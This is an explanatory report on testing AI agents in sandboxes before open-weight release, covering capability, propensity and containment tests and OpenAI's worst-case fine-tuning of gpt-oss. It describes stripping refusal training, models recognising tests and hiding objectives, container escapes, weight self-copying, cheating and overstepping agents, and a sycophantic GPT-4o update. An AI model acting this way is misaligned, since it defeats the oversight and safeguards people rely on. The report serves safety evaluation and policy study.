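# Testing AI agents in a sandbox before their weights are published

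## What a sandboxed agent test measures and what publishing the weights removes

Sandboxed testing means running an AI agent in a closed computing environment to learn what it can do and how it behaves before it gets near real systems. AI developers test their own agents this way before release, and government institutes and outside auditors run similar tests. Release takes two main forms. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and let people use it remotely, while others publish the model as files that anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. The tests look much the same in both cases, but they justify different conclusions.

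### Weights, agents and sandboxes

Current AI models are neural networks, and a model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network produces useful output. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and hosted if users can reach it only through servers that its provider controls.

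"Open source" is a stricter label than "open weight". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, that most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data. They sort release into seven levels, from models that no outsider can access to models that come with everything needed to rebuild them. The most important step for testing is in the middle of that scale, where the weights leave the provider's machines.

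Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, usually to fit it to a particular job. It changes the weights and needs far less computing than the original training. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Because its effect lies entirely in the weights, someone who has the weights can often remove it with further fine-tuning.

A language model alone only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, some memory and a loop in which to take one step after another. The agent can then write files, run programs or browse the web in pursuit of a goal, with little human oversight. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to test design from Claude's developer, Anthropic, stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating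 the scaffold and the model together. Tools and computing budget matter too, so a test result applies to one specific combination of weights, scaffold, tools and budget.

The sandbox is the closed environment in which the agent acts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes software for building sandboxes. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Testers can restrict the agent's tools, including whether it can execute code. They can isolate the host, the physical machine that runs the sandbox. They can also restrict network access or cut off the internet entirely. A test of harmless office work may need only light isolation. For high-risk tests, AISI recommends strong virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer.

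### One test from start to finish

AISI describes its test "The Last Ones" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. It imitates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. Experts planted weaknesses that form a chain of 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human specialist would need roughly 20 hours to complete the chain.

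The agent starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it. The scaffold gives the model this instruction and a description of its tools, such as a command line. The model writes a command, perhaps one that lists the machines it can reach. In AISI's toolkit, the model and the test software run outside the sandbox, and only the command goes in. A machine inside executes the command, the scaffold adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. This repeats until the agent finishes, gives up or hits a limit.

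One such limit is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 100 million tokens per run on this range and gives each model ten runs. For its narrower tasks, which each test a single skill such as finding a flaw in a website, it allows 2.5 million tokens and five attempts. Repeated attempts are necessary because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.

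Testers then score the agent. On the range, they count how many of the 32 steps it completed. In other tests, a grader (a program, another model or a person) checks the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books flights, the grader looks for a reservation in the database rather than relying on the agent's statement that it booked the flight.

Repeated attempts leave a choice about what to report. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

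pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds one time in five has a pass@1 of 20%, but its pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is about 67%. The probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k, where p is the success rate on a single attempt, and it falls as k grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate succeeds in three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. A company that puts an agent in front of customers wants p^k to be high, while an attacker with time to spare and nobody watching needs only a high pass@k, because one success is enough.

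Last, testers read the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote, every tool it called and everything the tools returned. A single transcript can run to dozens of pages and sometimes to the length of a novel, so testers increasingly use software to search them. Testers need the transcript because a pass rate doesn't show why an agent failed. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists refusing, giving up early, mishandling tools and running into a bug in the test as possible reasons, none of which shows that the task was beyond the model. A success can also mislead, because the agent may have cheated. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends transcript review partly to catch such cheating.

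Even when an agent succeeds without cheating, it does so in a simplified environment. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists three simplifications in this range: nobody defends the network, the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and someone built in a route to the goal.

### Capability, propensity and containment

Testers use sandboxed runs to settle three quite different matters, and a set-up that is good for one may be useless for another.

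Capability is what a model can do when testers push it. Testers measure capability by asking the model directly to do something dangerous and trying to bring out its best performance, which is called elicitation. Anything that holds the model back distorts the measurement, so UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American hosted models in their comparison. The public gets those models with the safeguards on.

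Propensity is what an agent tends to do unasked. An agent that breaks into a server when told to has shown skill and obedience, but not propensity. To study propensity, testers assign an ordinary job and see whether the agent does something nobody requested, such as using a password it came across or reporting success when it failed. The transcript matters more than the score here, because two agents with the same pass rate can differ widely in how much damage they do along the way. Some models can tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may behave differently in real use. This problem only partly affects capability tests.

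Containment is whether the sandbox keeps the agent from affecting anything outside it. AISI wrote in 2025 that its main worry was agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but that it increasingly tested whether an agent could escape on purpose. The result depends on the sandbox's security as much as on the agent. If nothing gets out during a run, the agent may have been unable to escape or may never have tried, and only a test that invites it to try can show which.

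### What a provider can do after release

No test catches everything, so providers of hosted models keep controls they can use after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to such controls when the weights are public. The main ones are affected as follows.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
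|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can search usage for signs of abuse | Copies run on private machines, out of the developer's sight |
| Filters on requests and answers | They run on the provider's servers, where users cannot remove them | The developer can supply filters, and users can leave them out |
| Account checks and bans | The provider can check who its customers are and shut them out | Anyone with a copy can keep using it |
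| Patches | One change reaches every user | The developer can offer a new version; old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | The provider can end the service or go back to an earlier version | Existing copies remain in use |

Two OpenAI releases show the difference in the last row. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

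AISI's July 2026 statement lists much the same options: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses come to light, controlling access, and withdrawing the model. Once the weights are published, AISI writes, "these options are lost permanently". A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later.

Some protections remain after the weights are published. Refusal training travels with the weights and stops users who make no effort to remove it. Websites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle for casual users but a weak one for determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. The largest models also need expensive hardware. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one well-equipped group can strip out the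 safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, so the admission comes partly from a company with an interest in playing down the risk.

Safeguards can fail on hosted models too. Users find prompts that get past them, and customers have overridden refusals through the fine-tuning services that some providers sell. Thieves could also steal the weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A hosted provider has a chance to notice such failures and act on most of them, but it can no more recall stolen weights than published ones.

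### What openness gives in return

AISI lists gains as well as losses from publishing the weights. People can run an open-weight model without sending data to its maker. They can adapt it to a special task and pay only for the computing. They can build on it without worrying that a provider will change or discontinue it. Some safety research also requires the weights, including AISI's own work on the inner workings of models.

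A large part of the case for publishing weights is financial. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Bengio and colleagues, and published weights let people who could never afford that build on them, for instance by fine-tuning a model for a language with few speakers. Tse and colleagues add that open weights have a political benefit because they spread the power to build and govern AI beyond a few rich firms and countries.

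Microsoft (2026) also argues in an open letter that openness makes AI safer. According to the letter, closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure, while open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses, as with open-source software. The comparison with open-source software is a good one for finding weaknesses, although Bengio and colleagues caution that more eyes make discovery likelier without guaranteeing it. It is weaker for fixing them. People who run an open-source web server usually want the security patch, but someone who uses a model to break into other people's computers wants the unpatched version, which is already on their disk. AISI counts stability among the benefits of open models because the maker cannot change them, but for the same reason the maker cannot patch them.

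### One score under two kinds of release

The developer of a hypothetical model called Heron tests it on 40 hacking tasks in a sandbox, with one scaffold and five attempts at each task. Heron solves 12. The transcripts show that it refused 10 of the others on every attempt and tried the remaining 18 without success. In a separate set of office tasks, it ignores a password that the testers left exposed. It never leaves the sandbox during either set of tasks.

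If the developer hosts Heron, it will run the same weights in much the same scaffold, with added filters and account checks. The score of 12 out of 40 then fairly describes how much hacking help the service gives a user who doesn't get round the safeguards. The 10 refusals count in Heron's favour. If someone does get round the safeguards, the developer may see it in the logs and close the gap, so the estimate can be somewhat wrong without lasting consequences.

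Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. Somebody may then fine-tune the refusals away. If Heron can solve all 10 tasks it refused, its true total is 22. It might solve even more, because the 18 failures came from one configuration, and a better scaffold or a bigger budget might turn some of them into successes. The developer knows only that Heron can solve at least 12. Tse and colleagues draw the general rule that assessors can judge a hosted model as the provider means to run it, but must judge open weights by "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible". In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also want evaluation methods made for open-weight models.

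A careful developer might train the refusals out of a private copy and repeat the test. Tse and colleagues use the term safety gap for the increase in a model's dangerous capability once its safeguards are gone. If the copy solves 19, the difference between 12 and 19 is a rough measure of what refusal training contributes while Heron is hosted, but an assessment of a published Heron should start from 19.

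The other two findings also mean something different once the weights are published. Heron's good conduct with the password is evidence about these weights in this scaffold, and anyone who retrains the model creates a different agent. The intact sandbox is evidence that the developer's laboratory was secure during the test, but people who download Heron need not use a sandbox. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks for now, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than hosted release does. That is a reason to put misuse first, but it does not replace testing what the retrained versions do.

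Even a score of 19 out of 40 does not settle whether to publish Heron. The score is evidence about absolute risk, the total risk the model poses. Many developers and policymakers also consider marginal risk, the risk a release would add to that from models and tools already available. If a model that anyone can download today solves 20 of the same 40 tasks, Heron may add very little risk. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one.

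## What a test of one configuration can say about all the others

Heron's 12 out of 40 was the score of one set of weights in one scaffold, with one set of tools and one budget. To see how far such a number carries, it helps to write the score as a function:

s(w, h, t, b)

The weights are w, the scaffold (or harness) is h, the tools are t and the computing budget is b. A configuration, c, is one choice of all four. A sandbox test measures s for one or a few configurations, with some error because results vary between attempts.

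A provider that hosts a model knows its weights w exactly, since nobody else can change them, and it knows the scaffolds and budgets it sells. It can test those few configurations and take the results more or less at face value. Those tests may not cover scaffolds that customers attach themselves, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the company that trains a model neither builds nor controls most scaffolds. But the provider still controls the weights and filters, and it can test again if it notices customers getting far more out of the model than its testers did.

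Once the weights are public, users can vary all four. Someone who means harm will pick whichever affordable configuration works best, so the relevant quantity is a maximum:

M(C) = the highest s(c) among all configurations that cost at most C

The cost C includes money, computing and skilled labour. Tse and colleagues list many options for the weights alone, including fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of the network), merging the model with another one and distillation (training a second model to imitate it). M(C) cannot fall as C rises, and it tends to rise with time because hardware gets cheaper and scaffolds improve. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) noted that a model might one day use as tools other models that did not exist when it was tested. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to consider M(C) over the whole time that people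 keep copies.

Accidents call for a different quantity. Most people who download a model want help with code or paperwork and use whatever scaffold is at hand. If q(c) is the share of all use that happens in configuration c, and r(c) is the rate at which the agent does damage there, the overall accident rate is an average:

accident rate = the sum of q(c) × r(c) over all configurations

Nobody knows q(c) for published weights, since nobody collects usage data from private machines.

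### Why a low score proves less than a high one

If the tested configuration c₀ costs no more than C, then by the definition of a maximum

M(C) ≥ s(c₀)

If s(c₀) is high, M(C) is high too, and results from other configurations can't lower it. The agent has the capability, as long as it didn't cheat or get lucky. If s(c₀) is low, the inequality shows only that M(C) is at least that low number. Heron's first test set a lower bound of 12 tasks, and the test without refusals raised it to 19, but neither test gave an upper bound.

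Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that AI evaluations in general can establish lower bounds on capability, but not upper bounds.

Low scores can support the conclusion that a model is safe to publish, but only with an extra premise about the uplift M(C) − s(c₀). If similar models have never gained more than 10 tasks from better scaffolds and bigger budgets, a tester might put Heron's maximum at 29. That premise comes from experience with other models and can be false for a new one. It also depends on how hard the testers tried to find the maximum. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of the gpt-oss models, OpenAI's researchers concede that they may have underestimated the maximum, partly because they gave the agents only basic browser and terminal tools.

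### Why a high score can overstate the danger

So far s has been a score in a sandbox, which is usually easier than the real world. UK AISI's account of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that completed one of the institute's cyber ranges, describes a score biased in both directions. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so the score was probably too low. But the range had no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, which inflated the score. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

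The two biases fit into one line of arithmetic:

success in the world = tested score + uplift − what real defences take away

Uplift depends on the attacker's money and skill, the last term depends on the victim's security, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. Publishing the weights increases uplift because attackers can then change them, but a company's defences work about as well against a downloaded model as against a hosted one. So the complaint that a range was too easy is fair as a point about absolute risk under either kind of release, but it gives little reason to think the difference in risk between them is smaller. The complaint is weaker still if attackers can choose their targets, because they will look for networks that resemble the range.

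### The three questions after publication

For capability, the argument about the maximum applies as it stands. Containment and propensity need separate treatment.

One containment worry is that a hosted model might copy its own weights off the developer's servers and out of the provider's control. Publication deliberately puts every copy out of the provider's control, so an extra copy made by the model changes little. Self-copying is still a serious concern before release, because the developer can still decide not to publish. Testers also have reason to keep the result as a measure of capability, since the skills that would get an agent out of the developer's network would also help it get into other networks.

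Testing an agent in the developer's sandbox does not show whether the sandboxes that users build will contain it. Much open-source agent software relies on containers, a lighter kind of isolation in which programs share the host's operating system. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that leading models could break out of badly configured containers. A newer model saturated their benchmark within about two months.

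An agent's tendency to overstep matters as much after its weights are published as before. Most people who download an agent don't want to make it dangerous, and they give it their own files and passwords. Suppose it does something destructive in one job out of 10,000. A developer that ran 1,000 test jobs would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users then gave the agent half a million jobs a day, it would cause about 50 accidents a day. A company hosting the agent could spot the pattern in its logs, but users running private copies would each see only their own accident.

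### Arguments that good conduct in a test proves nothing elsewhere

Four papers from 2026 challenge the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in use. The most formal argument is in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). Let R be the regime the agent is in, either test or deployment. The agent sees Z, which is everything that reaches it, and then takes an action A. Z doesn't include R itself but may reveal it through the wording of a prompt, the choice of tools or quirks of formatting. Santos-Grueiro calls this regime leakage and measures it by the mutual information I(Z; R), which is zero if Z reveals nothing about R. If test and deployment are equally likely and Z reveals R completely, it is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

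The agent can respond to R only through what it sees, so its actions cannot carry more information about R than Z does:

I(A; R) ≤ I(Z; R)

A standard inequality then limits how far the agent's actions can differ between the two regimes. If the harm from any action lies between 0 and B, the difference in expected harm between test and deployment obeys

difference ≤ B × √(2 × I(Z; R))

With complete leakage, the right-hand side is larger than B, so the bound does not rule out an agent that is harmless in every test and as harmful as possible afterwards. To guarantee a difference of at most a tenth of B, testers would have to reduce I(Z; R) to 0.005. At that level, even the best possible guesser who saw everything the agent sees could tell tests from real use at most 55% of the time. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments in which models already tell them apart substantially better than chance.

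The theorem limits how far behaviour can diverge, but it is not evidence that behaviour does diverge. A model that recognises every test may still act the same way everywhere. The proof also uses the same measure of harm for testing and real use. An agent that deletes a database in a sandbox and another in a real company behaves consistently, but only the second deletion harms anyone. The bound therefore applies only if testers score the sandbox deletion as though the database had been real.

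Publishing the weights raises a more basic problem because it lets other people fine-tune the model. The theorem compares one policy (a rule for choosing actions) in two regimes. Fine-tuning creates a new policy, so the bound no longer applies, however realistic the test was. The bound does apply to unmodified copies, but the publisher will find it hard to use because, unlike a hosted provider, it has no real sessions to model its tests on when the copies run on private machines.

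Santos-Grueiro's companion paper, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026), illustrates the problem using imaginary agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in deployment. One agent always avoids lava, another depends on the guardrails and fails without them, and a third takes a shortcut through the lava whenever guardrails are scarce. All three pass the test. The general theorem assumes that testers observe a finite set of situations, that agents can respond to cues, and that two possible agents behave the same in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test limited to those situations can tell the two apart. The conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and says that testing remains informative.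 The theorem does not establish how probable the bad agent is, which a developer deciding whether to release the weights would want to know.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply similar reasoning to regulation. They reviewed 21 laws, standards and voluntary codes and argue that many treat behavioural tests as evidence for things such tests cannot establish. In their scheme, behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present but not that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals such an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that has none.

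Seth and Sankarapu argue that physics and chemistry limit how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that advanced AI has no comparable limits. They are answering the objection that regulators approve those products on probabilistic evidence. Their answer is strongest for published weights, because no operator sets the conditions in which people run them.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model, for example from probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from the network's internal activity. Publishing the weights helps because anyone can probe weights they have downloaded, while outside auditors usually lack the access they would need to probe a hosted model. However, the finding would hold only for the weights that the auditor probed, and Seth and Sankarapu admit that evidence from inside the model might be just as fragile.

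Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticize a narrower kind of test, questionnaires that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. They argue that the answers can measure a broad tendency like safety only if they generalize across scaffolds and situations. They especially doubt that the answers generalize across scaffolds. An agent receives long, messy input rather than a few clean sentences, and it can do far more than choose an option. It also reacts to the results of its own actions and uses memory and planning that the scaffold supplies.

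Their remedy is to put agents into realistic scenarios, so the paper is partly an argument for sandbox tests. But a sandbox result has to meet the same two conditions before it can support conclusions about use in general. Evidence on the scaffold condition is mixed. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that two of three scaffolds barely changed average safety scores, while the third lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8 on the same questions.

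### Evidence that falls short of proof

These arguments succeed against anyone who treats a clean test as proof. Most decisions don't need proof, and a test can be useful if it changes the probabilities. Say that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has some harmful tendency. The test would catch such an agent 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is

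(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9%

A second clean test in an independent set-up would lower the probability that the agent has the tendency to below 4%. For Santos-Grueiro's indistinguishable agents, the detection rate is zero, so a clean result leaves the probability at 20%. The disagreement is therefore about how often a test would catch an agent that has the tendency.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest deliberately training models to have a known bad tendency, and counting how often the test exposes these "model organisms" in various scaffolds and situations. However, a model that developed the tendency by itself might hide it better. If a quarter of the harmful agents in the example could recognise any test, no number of clean results would bring the probability that an agent is harmful below about 6%.

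Within that limit, testers can gain a lot by varying the configuration. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much, using the statistics of measurement error. Their reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well a ranking of models would hold up under other scaffolds and tasks. Let V be the variance due to lasting differences between models, and X the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. With n scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks,

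reliability = V / (V + X/n)

If V and X are equal, the reliability of a test with one scaffold can't exceed 0.5, no matter how many tasks the test contains. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.8. On the public benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.1. A developer with money for more testing should often spend it on more scaffolds rather than more tasks.

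The formula assumes that future scaffolds resemble the ones in the sample, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for a determined attacker. If testers draw 300 configurations at random from those people actually use, run each once and see no overstep, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such runs would produce one. But an attacker chooses configurations deliberately and needs only one that works. To learn about M(C), testers have to search for the most dangerous configuration with a budget like the attacker's, and the result is only a lower bound.

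| Test result | Reading for a hosted model | Reading for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| High capability score | The service has the skill, at least against targets as weak as those in the test; safeguards may block its use | Anyone who can reproduce the configuration has the skill, with the same caveat about targets |
| Low capability score | A fair estimate for the configurations on offer | A lower bound on what a determined user can reach |
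| Agent oversteps | A fault the provider can patch for everyone | A fault that stays in every copy its owner doesn't replace |
| Agent never oversteps | Evidence about similar use, which the provider can check against its logs | Weaker evidence about unmodified copies in similar scaffolds; almost none about retrained versions |
| Agent stays in the sandbox | Evidence about the provider's own containment | No evidence about users' sandboxes |
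| Agent copies its weights out | A direct threat to the provider's control | A sign of skill and propensity; the extra copy matters little |

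## Worst-case fine-tuning by developers before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train a private copy to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might after release. It then tests that copy in a sandbox and considers the result when deciding whether to release the model. The score is still a lower bound on how dangerous the model could be made, but if the developer has more money and better methods than most attackers, few of them are likely to beat it, so it can serve as a rough estimate of the maximum. Tse and colleagues go further and say simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what users could extract, but this holds only for attackers who can't get more out of the model than the testers did.

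OpenAI carried out the first detailed study of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July to do more safety testing, according to *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an article from the European think tank CFG. OpenAI's paper on the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that earlier practice was incomplete. Developers of open models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, but attackers can use a modified version.

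### OpenAI's assumed attacker

The attacker in the study knows machine learning, can collect data on a dangerous subject and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts a task many times and the score of each attempt determines how the weights change. The attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so somebody else's weights are useful.

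To play the attacker, OpenAI used its most effective in-house methods and the same training software as for its own reasoning models. That puts this attacker near the top of the four groups that Tse and colleagues distinguish. From least to most capable, these are ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams, and actors whose money and expertise rival an AI developer's. A study of such a capable attacker should also cover the less capable groups, as long as OpenAI's methods were better than theirs.

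OpenAI measured danger against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The relevant level here is "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers did not fine-tune for self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to High in that category and they doubted that more training would change that.

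OpenAI compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. If this version scored below o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below High as well. To assess marginal risk, OpenAI also compared it with three Chinese models whose weights were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Removing refusals and training in biology

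The researchers first ran a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and after some mild tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The researchers then trained the model in biology and gave it a web browser, because browsing had substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk in earlier OpenAI work. The training data included public and in-house biology questions and the browsing tasks behind OpenAI's Deep Research product. The model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers also built a dataset for that skill. They had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

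OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own on the result.

| Test | Task | Expert level | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, about level with the three open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people seldom write down | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
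| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining what went wrong in experiments based on 52 unpublished protocols | The 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the three open models |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

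Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. On Gryphon Free Response, the clearest case, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model outscored the experts. Anyone reading only the first score would have concluded that the model was useless for this purpose. Attackers with much less money than the one OpenAI imagined could probably get much of the same gain, since removing refusals is among the cheapest changes to make to a model and anyone can attach a browser.

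Another attempt to find hidden ability, asking many copies of gpt-oss the same question and taking the most common answer, did not raise the score. Restoring missing knowledge also looked unpromising. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The cut had apparently done little to reduce gpt-oss's ability, which suggests that an attacker would gain little by restoring the data, but also that removing it was a weak defence.

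### Training on 264 hacking challenges

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program, file or website to find hidden text. Some were at high-school or college level, and others had no rating. The model worked in a container with a command line, hacking tools and a browser. Because solutions to old competition puzzles are easy to find online, the researchers had o3 list the websites that carried them. They then blocked those sites, along with any page that contained the answer, and saw no cheating.

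OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and added five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium. In the medium range, the agent must move through several machines belonging to an online shop, using an unprotected server, a flaw in how the site queries its database, and leaked passwords. OpenAI expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

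The training made little difference. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges unless it received hints.

The researchers then tried training the model on successful transcripts from a stronger in-house model, and having it propose several next commands at each step and pick the best. Neither method improved performance by more than four percentage points.

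An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, OpenAI changed the usual formula for repeated attempts to

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the inferred success rate of a single attempt, and α accounts for an agent's tendency to repeat the same failure on a task. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. With p at 5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would then be 40%, whereas 100 independent attempts would make success almost certain.

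OpenAI fitted this curve to the scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. This estimate is rough, and probably too low if there are challenges the model cannot solve, because the formula assumes that enough attempts will solve any challenge. Needing so many attempts would be more of an obstacle to attacking a live network, where every attempt risks discovery, than to searching open-source code for flaws, where someone can fail hundreds of times in private.

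### Why biology scores rose and hacking scores didn't

On the hacking tests, gpt-oss had never refused, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser barely helped either. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something that helped with the task in only 4%.

The model was held back mostly by a lack of general skill as an agent. It misunderstood time limits, waited on slow commands, made mistakes in calling its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in agent work, so the researchers weren't surprised that extra hacking practice didn't fix these problems. The biology tests required less of this skill. Most of them consist of questions, and a model that can recall the answer or look it up will score well once it stops refusing to reply.

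The study gives no general figure for uplift, because OpenAI's fine-tuning brought out much more ability than the released model had shown in one field but little more in the other. A developer can't tell from the released model's score how much fine-tuning would add. The hacking result also depends on gpt-oss's particular weaknesses. A model with better general skills and less knowledge of hacking might gain much more from the same 264 challenges.

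### How the study's limits affect its conclusions

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities that were already public, without significantly advancing the frontier. When its study appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, the abstract described the net new harm from the release as "limited".

The failure to improve at hacking is the weakest part of the evidence. The agents had only basic tools, although other researchers had already got better results from scaffolds that keep track of progress and hand parts of the job to sub-agents. Such a scaffold might prevent failures like losing track of time and dropping a good approach. The training data covered cryptography well but contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Casper and colleagues point out that the success of a fine-tuning attack can depend on the learning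 rate, the number of steps and the choice of data, so a disappointing run doesn't rule out a better one. They also cite work in which training on a few examples and longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above the advertised level.

The comparison with other open models errs in the opposite direction, exaggerating the risk that gpt-oss added. OpenAI didn't have the capacity to fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as well, so it compared the most dangerous gpt-oss it could make with versions of those models that hadn't been fine-tuned to be dangerous. This strengthens the case that the added risk was small, but it also means the study can't be used to determine how dangerous the models already in circulation were. OpenAI's researchers caution that developers should watch absolute risk too.

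Most of the tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some margins of error are several percentage points wide, so small differences between models mean little.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticize its method before the release. One of them, the nonprofit METR, evaluates advanced AI models and published its review in October 2025. METR read an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts of test runs, and then met the researchers, but it didn't repeat the experiments. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, because OpenAI had tried the method on that model first.

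METR could recommend only steps that OpenAI could complete within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain, and it took no position on whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, but it says its conclusions did not change.

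METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. Some of them noticeably improved the test. METR recommended training the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA and reran all the models.

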